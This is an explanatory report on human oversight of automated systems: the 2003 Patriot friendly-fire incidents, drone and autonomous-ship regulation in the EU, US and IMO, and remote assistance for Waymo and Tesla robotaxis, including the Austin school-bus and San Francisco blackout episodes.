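During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews worked near their launchers rather than over a long-distance link, but like remote operators, they had to judge distant objects from a screen. Patriot's computers track and classify objects in the air and, according to MIT Technology Review, display their conclusions as icons. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, explains its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

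In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The system queried the aircraft electronically to check whether it was friendly, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

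The Patriot crew could check very little in that minute. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The Patriot unit's equipment lacked a second friend-or-foe code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The unit's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit, and had no wider picture of the airspace. The computer had already used the missing transponder reply to classify the aircraft as a missile, so the missing reply was not separate confirmation of the icon, although it looked like it.

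The British inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the crew was working alone, without full links to headquarters, not that software made the decision. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the system was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted its wrong identification. The operator approved the shot while relying almost entirely on information from the machine.

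The British board named eight groups of contributing factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the weapons Iraq actually had, and the rules of engagement were too weak to protect a misclassified aircraft. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedure.

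After this shooting, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. Hawley writes that the officer directing the units ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

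The second failure differed from the first because nobody meant to approve the shot. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the order would trigger it. The Army's board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight, but Hawley considered that hindsight. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). The pilot's father, himself a former combat pilot, told the newspaper that he did not hold the operators responsible.

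The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas; eight of the engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. But the system was designed for heavy missile attacks, and this war involved about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, crews would see 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so about four in five alarms would be false. The board recommended giving operators more control.

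*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that the operators' training never included this information. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that officers' wider awareness skills had atrophied because 12 years of training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles.

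The Tornado shooting is only partly an example of automation bias. People in the laboratory experiments had reliable instruments that contradicted the computer, but the Patriot crew had none, so more vigilance in that minute might not have saved the aircraft. Working codes, a link to headquarters or narrower criteria might have saved it. People also misidentify targets without this kind of automation. In a third incident described by the Defense Science Board, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot unit that the aircraft's crew mistook for an enemy one.

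Hawley doubts that people can reasonably be asked to supervise such a system closely. The Army had long required "positive human control" over air-defence weapons without clearly defining it, and in Hawley's experience officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

### Too little trust, and designs that help

People can also trust machines too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster over it, even after seeing the algorithm do better. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to whether a particular AI had been well tested. When the adviser was well trained, participants were more likely to change their answers on a human's advice than on an AI's.

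Organisations can overcorrect in the same way. After the second Patriot shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting permission was often too slow for ballistic missiles and that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

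Better displays can help people decide when to trust a machine. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator an imperfect aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change from moment to moment judged better when to follow it, and stalled less often, than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. A Patriot icon that showed how closely an object matched the criteria for a missile might have had a similar effect, though this is speculation.

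Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In an online experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) found that measures such as asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI more than explaining its advice did. People liked the most effective designs least. Horowitz and Kahn also had participants answer before seeing any advice, so people who see the machine's answer from the start may rely on it more than those in the survey did.

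All of these checks take time. A robotaxi stopped behind a parked van can usually wait ten seconds while an assistant forms an independent view of the road, but ten seconds is a sixth of the time available to a Patriot crew with a minute to decide.

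## Drones and crewless ships: one label for two kinds of control

European and American law treat a drone that a person steers with a joystick and a drone that plans its own route as the same kind of aircraft, because neither has a pilot on board. Shipping regulators have also put remotely controlled and self-navigating ships under one code. The detailed provisions of these rules usually do distinguish between the two kinds of control, mostly in the parts about staff and the control link.

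### An aircraft without a pilot on board

The legal category of pilotless aircraft is older than the drone industry. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind international aviation law, forbids flying an aircraft "without a pilot" over another country unless that country gives special permission. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), established by the treaty and now a UN agency, takes those words to mean no pilot on board, so on its reading the article covers remotely controlled aircraft as well as autonomous ones.

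Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, defines an unmanned aircraft as one that flies, or is meant to fly, either autonomously or under remote piloting, "without a pilot on board" (*Article 1*, online edition by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, 2018). The regulation does not cover military or police flights.

Section 44801 of title 49 of the US Code defines an unmanned aircraft as one "operated without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". The definition doesn't mention remote control or autonomy.

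Under both definitions, an aircraft can carry people and still be unmanned. An air taxi with four passengers and no controls on board would qualify. If the passengers had a button for an emergency landing, the taxi would arguably no longer be unmanned in the United States, but it would still be unmanned in the EU because a passenger with a button isn't a pilot.

### Europe: whether anybody can intervene

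Regulation 2018/1139 also defines the remote pilot in a way that covers two different jobs. A remote pilot may work the controls by hand, which is teleoperation. When the aircraft flies automatically, the remote pilot may instead monitor its course while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time", which is supervisory control.

A second law, Regulation 2019/947, governs how people operate drones. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". Suppose a drone surveys a field by flying to 40 points in turn, while the farmer holds a tablet and can call it back. The software does all the flying, but the farmer is still a remote pilot and the operation is not autonomous. The definition depends on whether a person can still intervene, unlike SAE's vocabulary for cars, which depends on who or what performs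 the driving task.

Autonomous operations have to meet stricter conditions. The EU's "open" category covers low-risk flights that need no advance permission. The drone must weigh under 25 kg and stay in sight and below 120 metres. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) explains that autonomous drones can't use this category because its checks aren't thorough enough for them. They can fly in the "specific" category, where the authorities can demand stronger evidence for riskier flights, and in the "certified" category, which resembles ordinary aviation.

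The operator's duties change too. In the specific category, an operator normally has to designate a remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous operation, Regulation 2019/947 instead requires the operator to make sure that someone is assigned each of the pilot's responsibilities and tasks in every phase of the flight.

EASA's explanation doesn't quite match the regulation, however. EASA describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies without a pilot, and an automatic drone as one that follows a preset route and needs a pilot for anything its programmers did not foresee. So a parcel drone with very capable software and a pilot who can order it home is autonomous by EASA's description, but its flight is not an autonomous operation under the regulation. A simple drone that follows a fixed route with no radio link is only automatic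 by EASA's description, but its flight is an autonomous operation under the regulation. The regulation's test is easier to apply, since checking whether a command link works is much simpler for an inspector than checking whether software can handle every emergency.

### The international distinction

ICAO distinguishes remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones in nearly the same way as the EU regulation. Its manual on remotely piloted aircraft describes them as unmanned aircraft flown from a remote pilot station, and autonomous aircraft as unmanned aircraft that do not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. EASA's *Types of drone the Regulation refers to* classifies whole systems the same way, with remotely piloted and fully autonomous systems as subcategories of unmanned systems.

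ICAO has written its international standards for remotely piloted aircraft and left autonomous aircraft for later. Its licensing standards have included a remote pilot licence since November 2022. Drones on international flights share airspace with airliners, and air traffic controllers need somebody who can answer a call and follow an instruction. A remote pilot can do that from the ground using existing procedures.

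### The American proposal to do without a pilot

Most commercial drone flights in the United States come under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which dates from 2016 and puts one person, the remote pilot in command, in charge. The pilot must be able to direct the aircraft and needs a waiver to fly more than one at a time. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the pilot or a network of observers must also keep the drone in view throughout the flight. This seriously limits drone use after a disaster, when the area to be inspected may stretch for dozens of miles.

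On 7 August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, which would make drone flights beyond visual line of sight routine. *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists parcel delivery, farming, inspection and public safety among the uses, and notes that drones still could not carry people. *Part 108*, a guide from the drone software company AirData, describes Part 107 as a rule for individual remote pilots and Part 108 as a rule for organisations. The maximum drone weight would rise from 55 to 1,320 pounds.

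The proposal replaces the pilot in command with two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all the company's flights. Flight coordinators would oversee flights in progress and intervene if necessary. One coordinator could oversee several drones. Neither job would require an FAA pilot certificate. The company would have to train people for both jobs and hold a permit or, for larger or riskier operations, a certificate. The FAA intended the rule for highly automated aircraft, which staff direct with simple commands such as "land" or "turn back".

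Part 108 would treat remote control and autonomy differently. It assumes supervisory control, so it would poorly suit a company that wanted to steer a drone by hand around the far side of a bridge pier.

There is a good case for dropping the pilot certificate, since a test of flying knowledge is a poor measure of whether someone can keep track of ten drones at once. But the experiments on supervision suggest that this is a difficult skill, especially when a machine fails without raising an alert. The proposal would largely let companies decide who has that skill, and they save money by giving each coordinator more drones.

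### The dispute over right of way, and the missed deadline

DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that the proposal had drawn more than 3,000 public comments by October 2025. One of the sharpest disputes is over right of way. Under Part 107, the drone always gives way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the exceptions to this, including aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas.

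AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants to keep the existing principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way. It also wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. AOPA has a point, because a pilot can't give way to a small drone without seeing it. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period to ask specifically about right of way and the broadcasting equipment.

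Congress had required a final rule by 7 December 2026, sixteen months after the proposal. The FAA missed that deadline (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). On 8 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews federal regulations, which had received it on 10 July. The text was not public when the FAA submitted it (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026), so the staff roles in the final version may differ from the proposed ones. Companies still rely on Part 107 and individual waivers or exemptions.

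### From four degrees to "modes of operation"

The UN agency for shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), began in 2018 to work out how its rules apply to such ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). For this exercise it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy:

- Degree one: seafarers on board run the ship, with some automated processes that may at times go unsupervised.
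- Degree two: somebody elsewhere controls the ship, but there are seafarers on board who can take over.
- Degree three: somebody elsewhere controls the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: the ship's own operating system makes decisions and determines actions.

Two of these four "degrees of autonomy" are remote control. The scale also mixes two criteria, since degrees two and three differ only in whether there is a crew on board, while degrees three and four differ in who or what makes the decisions. IMO did say that the degrees were not a ranking and that a ship could pass through several of them on one voyage.

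In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code refers to "modes of operation" (autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board) rather than the degrees of autonomy.

The name still reflects the old confusion of remote control with autonomy. The code defines a maritime autonomous surface ship as one that, "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". A ship that somebody steers from an office the whole way hardly fits that definition, but it is still covered because the code applies to cargo ships with systems for "autonomous or remote operations". The code even covers single functions on a ship with a crew, though ordinary automation on a conventional ship doesn't qualify.

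The modes improve on the degrees. For each mode, the ship's operating plan should identify which functions are autonomous and which are remotely operated, whether a human or software performs and supervises each function, and where those people are. The code divides navigation into planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and following the route, so software could keep a ship on its route while a person ashore decides every manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The plan separates where a person is from who or what decides, which neither the four degrees nor the word "unmanned" does.

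### Whether the code binds anybody

The code is not mandatory. The committee's resolution invites governments to put it into effect from 1 July 2026, and the code's provisions use "should" rather than "must". The code excludes warships and applies only where a government decides that the ordinary rules are impracticable or insufficient for a particular ship.

A government can still make the code binding under its own law. The collision regulations and SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, remain binding either way, so a crewless ship must take account of other traffic even before a stricter code takes effect.

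IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* sets out the plan for a mandatory version of the voluntary code, which the committee aims to adopt in 2030 and bring into force in 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. Before then, governments are supposed to collect experience with the voluntary code, but the working group ran out of time to design that phase and left it for the next session, in December 2026.

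### The master, the operations centre and the link

Under the code, every ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever the ship's mode of operation. This follows the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires each ship to be in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time, and each new one should have time to understand the situation before taking over. Even when software draws up the voyage plan, the master should approve it before the ship uses it.

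The code also expects crew and remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. That is a lot to ask of someone on a quiet night watch, given how far the attention of Cummings's volunteers drifted in four hours. The code does say that watch duties should be designed to keep people attentive, and there is often more time to react at sea than on a road. If two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each and notice each other six nautical miles apart, they have 12 minutes before they meet, though they may have much less in a crowded strait.

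A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. It should be secure against intruders, and its operators should be able to see the state of the link and know which location is in control. Two locations should never be able to control a ship at once. A failure at the centre should not put the ship in danger.

The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A centre that runs several ships should have a staffing document for each, and a watchkeeping plan that every government concerned has approved. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. This is vague, but a fixed limit would be hard to justify, since steering one ship into harbour may take more attention than watching five in mid-ocean.

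The code sets no figure for the link's latency or bandwidth. The connection should be good enough for safe operation and should keep its full capacity after any single failure. Urgent data should take priority when capacity drops, and the requirements should be set separately for each mode and each phase of the voyage. This last provision partly restores the distinction between remote control and autonomy, because a link that is good enough for checking on a self-navigating ship in the Atlantic may be inadequate for steering it remotely into a lock.

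### What an empty vehicle changes

Some risks are the same whether a person or software is in control. A 25 kg drone that hits a roof at 20 metres per second delivers about 5,000 joules in either case. A yacht crew that sees a container ship approaching needs it to obey the collision regulations, whoever or whatever is steering. The code requires compliance in both modes and adds that ships operated in either mode have no privilege over conventional ones. The FAA's right-of-way proposal takes the opposite approach to priority, but it also applies regardless of how much the drone's software decides.

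An empty ship also has no one aboard to do physical tasks. No one can walk to the engine room to check whether a fire alarm is genuine, so the code calls for a separate means of confirming it. Rescue equipment should work without a crew, since no one is there to throw a rope to a swimmer, and survivors who get on board should have shelter and a way to talk to the operations centre.

This last provision shows how much depends on whether anyone is on board. Under another part of the code, if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be there too. Read literally, that rule means a crewless ship that picked up three survivors would immediately need a master on board. The drafters presumably meant crew and technicians. The problem would be the same whether the ship was steered remotely or navigated itself.

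### Who has to be qualified

The single label is much less useful for deciding who needs which skills. The rules give quite different answers:

| Rules | Who is responsible | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| EU drones, a person can intervene | The remote pilot | Depends on the flight; often an online course and test |
| EU drones, autonomous operation | Whoever the operator's procedures assign | Depends on the authorisation |
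| US Part 107 | The remote pilot in command | FAA certificate, with a knowledge test but no flight test |
| US Part 108, as proposed | The company, through its supervisor and coordinators | Company training, no FAA pilot certificate |
| IMO's ship code | A human master, on board or ashore | Seafarer's standard, plus training in remote work |

Under the ship code, remote operators "at any level of responsibility" should at least meet the qualification requirements of the international convention on seafarers' training, whether they steer or watch software steer. The case for this rule is the same as the case for France requiring a driving licence of people who don't drive. But a seafarer's certificate is at best a partial test for a job that involves screens, several ships and long uneventful periods. The code adds training in remote operation but doesn't specify its content.

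Under IMO's code, a government may treat an operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the rules for keeping watch at sea also apply ashore. IMO's delegates knew they hadn't settled this question. According to IMO's report of the session, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience with such centres to decide it. The committee agreed to start with general provisions, then develop guidance, and write mandatory training standards later.

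### When the link fails

If the link fails, a remotely steered ship has no navigator, but a self-navigating ship lacks only a supervisor. The code doesn't name this difference, but its rules account for it. Each ship has an "operational envelope" that describes what it can do and under what conditions. If one system fails but the ship can still operate safely, it is in a degraded state and may continue. If it can't stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state planned in advance, such as holding position or dropping anchor. A ten-minute outage could therefore be a minor fault for a self-navigating ship and an emergency for a remotely steered one. At 15 knots, a ship travels about 4.6 km in that time.

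But the code also calls for the master to have the means to intervene when necessary, in every mode. A master ashore can intervene only through the link. If the link breaks, a self-navigating ship may be able to avoid every other vessel for hours, but the master is still responsible for it and can't intervene. The code doesn't specify how long this may last.

European drone law has a similar gap. When a drone loses its link, the remote pilot can't intervene, which seems to fit the regulation's definition of an autonomous operation. EASA's guidance excludes this case. The exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a hobby drone would leave the open category whenever its signal dropped. But the people underneath then depend on the drone's software alone, even though EASA considers the open category unsuitable for autonomous drones. EU product rules address this by requiring many drones built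 for the category to have a predictable way of regaining the link or, if that fails, of ending the flight with less risk to people below.

Britain has guidance specifically for remotely operated vessels. *MGN 703*, a notice on training their operators, tells owners to allocate enough remote operators to keep watch for the whole voyage. Owners have to count monitoring the link to the vessel as one of the tasks when they work out how many people they need.

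## Robotaxis and their remote staff: Waymo and Tesla

Waymo and Tesla both keep staff in operations centres to help robotaxis that get stuck. Waymo's staff answer questions and suggest routes, while Tesla's can also drive the car as a last resort. Both arrangements have gone wrong on public roads, in different ways.

### A school bus in Austin

Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged signs that tell other drivers to wait, were out. The road has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anybody, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student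 Passengers* (2026):

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent its remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
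6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

There was no crash, and five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, so the car's behaviour was hardly unusual for that street. But the car had already stopped, and it would probably have kept waiting without the agent's answer.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. Connection delay is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo puts its median one-way latency at about 150 ms for US centres, and the bus had been stopped long enough for four vehicles to pass it.

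### Advice that the software is free to reject

Under SAE's definitions this was remote assistance, so the software was driving the whole time. But the remote assistant's one-word answer turned a lawful stop into a violation.

Five weeks later, Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the software's ability to reject advice is fundamental to the company's safety model. Waymo's example was a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. That kind of check works for anything the sensors can detect in the car's path. On East Oltorf Street the path past the bus was apparently clear, so a check for obstacles gave the car no reason to stay put. The car had requested a fact about the scene because its software couldn't establish it with enough confidence, so the software had little basis for overruling the answer.

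Keeping the software in charge still has some value. If a child had stepped out from behind the bus, the car could have braked without waiting for remote staff in Michigan. So the arrangement protects people much better from collisions than from a remote worker misreading a scene.

Waymo could reduce the second risk by requiring two agents to agree, without seeing each other's answers, before a car drives past a possible school bus. One agent's answer might be enough to keep the car waiting. Requiring a second agent would take more staff time and lengthen some waits.

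### The other school bus violations

Waymo's software, rather than remote advice, explains most of what went wrong around school buses in Austin in autumn 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, traces the problem to a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025, the software would sometimes classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. Waymo changed the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

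In a letter, Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the new software, because the rollout took 12 days.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives a later count of 24 violations by Waymo cars, against more than 7,000 by all vehicles. The school district's assistant police chief called this a small drop in the bucket, but added that about 98% of people who received one citation did not receive a second. That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since its fleet drives far more miles than one person. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, tries to adjust for this in *NTSB Investigates Waymo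 School Bus Incidents*. He estimates very roughly that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). NHTSA plans to determine what caused the later incidents. If many of them involved a remote agent's answer, as the one on 12 January did, new driving software alone would not have prevented them.

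### Seven companies' answers to Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven declined to say how often their staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that a count of requests would reveal little about its software, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. May Mobility objected that companies don't measure interventions in the same way. Both are reasonable objections to publishing only a count. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and publishing that proportion would largely address Waymo's objection. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its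 remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The kind of help has changed, but the total could have gone up or down.

The companies were more open about where their staff work, and most gave at least one figure for latency:

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
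| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms from agent to car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for the Philippines |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

Markey's office compares these figures with research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The 300 ms figure comes from Neumeier's simulator experiment and refers to the round trip, or 150 ms each way. Waymo's American link would therefore be right at the limit, and its Philippine link, with a round trip of about 500 ms, would be well over it.

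However, that limit applies to someone steering a moving car. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waymo says an average request takes "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent spends looking at the scene. The Philippine link adds about 200 ms, which hardly matters when the car is standing still. It could matter if an agent approved a merge into moving traffic, because the gap might close before the answer arrived. The car would then depend on its own software to notice.

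The concern about driving licences is stronger. Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, while the other companies require American ones, apart from a few Motional employees who can't get a licence because of a physical disability. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules and retrains all agents every six months. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American driving test, and a foreign driver might not know, for example, about the duty to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in January was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't have caused that mistake.

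All seven companies also told Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. Aurora wrote that its trucks would not accept an unsafe recommendation, and Zoox that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Markey's office cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this claim. The incident is good evidence that the vehicles don't disregard all dangerous advice, but it may well be true that they won't follow advice into an obstacle they can detect.

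In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) conceded that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. Concern about them is bipartisan. The Star reports that Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, separately asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

### How many cars each Waymo agent serves

Waymo told Markey in February that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. Its fleet had just over 3,000 vehicles, so there were roughly 43 vehicles per agent on duty. About half of its agents were in the Philippines.

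The ratio overstates the load, because many cars are parked or charging at any moment. Waymo also said that its fleet drove more than four million miles a week. If the cars average 15 mph, which is only a guess at city speeds, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. Even if the agents never paused, they could give each car no more than about two and a half minutes of attention per hour of driving. So people can't be secretly driving Waymo's fleet remotely, which would take about one person per moving car.

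Waymo's agents wait in a pool rather than each watching 23 cars, and a computer assigns each request to someone certified for that kind of task. Some tasks are simple, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car clean, while others involve suggesting a path round an obstacle. A smaller, more experienced group, all in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

These figures are already dated. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), up from six in February. The 2,895 vehicles in NHTSA's November inquiry were nearly three-quarters of the company's vehicles, which suggests a fleet of about 3,900. Waymo has said requests per mile are falling and staffing will change accordingly, so the current ratio could be higher or lower.

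### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo said that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller power cuts.

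This time the requests came faster than the agents could answer them. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars at first treated the dark junctions as four-way stops and drove on, but that the requests multiplied towards evening and overloaded the system. Cars stood waiting at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

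City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). At a hearing, a city supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo had initially refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

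The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stoppage happened at one of these signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings involved no long wait. The software could evidently handle most of these junctions, and the human check Waymo had added for safety became the bottleneck.

If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, with all 70 agents free to respond and each answer taking 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about six minutes. In reality, the agents also served other cities, and a car that got through one dark junction soon reached another.

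In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering their requests for help in the order they arrive would then be a poor policy, because a blocked car can't act on its answer until the one in front has moved. Smith also questions whether a car should count as Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. He has been pressing SAE for four years to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition. With Matt Wansley, another legal scholar, he has called for emergency planning that covers overwhelmed remote staff.

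Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars should then send fewer requests to remote staff. That seems the right response to this failure, but it also removes a check that might occasionally have stopped a car from crossing at a bad moment. Having more agents on standby would preserve the check, but Waymo would have to pay people who usually have nothing to do.

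Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco again during the Fourth of July in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for self-driving cars during major events and emergencies. It is not clear whether a shortage of remote help caused the stalls this time.

News coverage of the December blackout also blurred the line between advice and control. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) uses "teleoperation" for everything from monitoring to control and cites as an example Waymo's staff, who only answer requests for advice from the cars and don't drive them. A reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the cars stopped because their remote drivers were busy.

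### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff can do everything Waymo's do and more. Tesla's letter to Markey lists commands for moving a car a short distance forwards or backwards, locking its doors, restarting its systems and changing its destination. If those fail, an operator may drive the car at up to 10 mph after the software checks the connection quality and the car's condition. Tesla says the purpose is to move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it.

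Companies have to report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA. Until May 2026 Tesla had the descriptions of its crashes redacted as confidential. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* quotes from the reports that are now public, and three of them describe a crash with a remote operator in control:

- **Austin, July 2025.** The software would not move the car forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The operator took over, sped up, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
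- **Austin, January 2026.** A safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph.
- **Houston, May 2026.** A car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out. It went onto a grassy slope, and as the operator tried to recover it, it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The crash damaged property but injured nobody.

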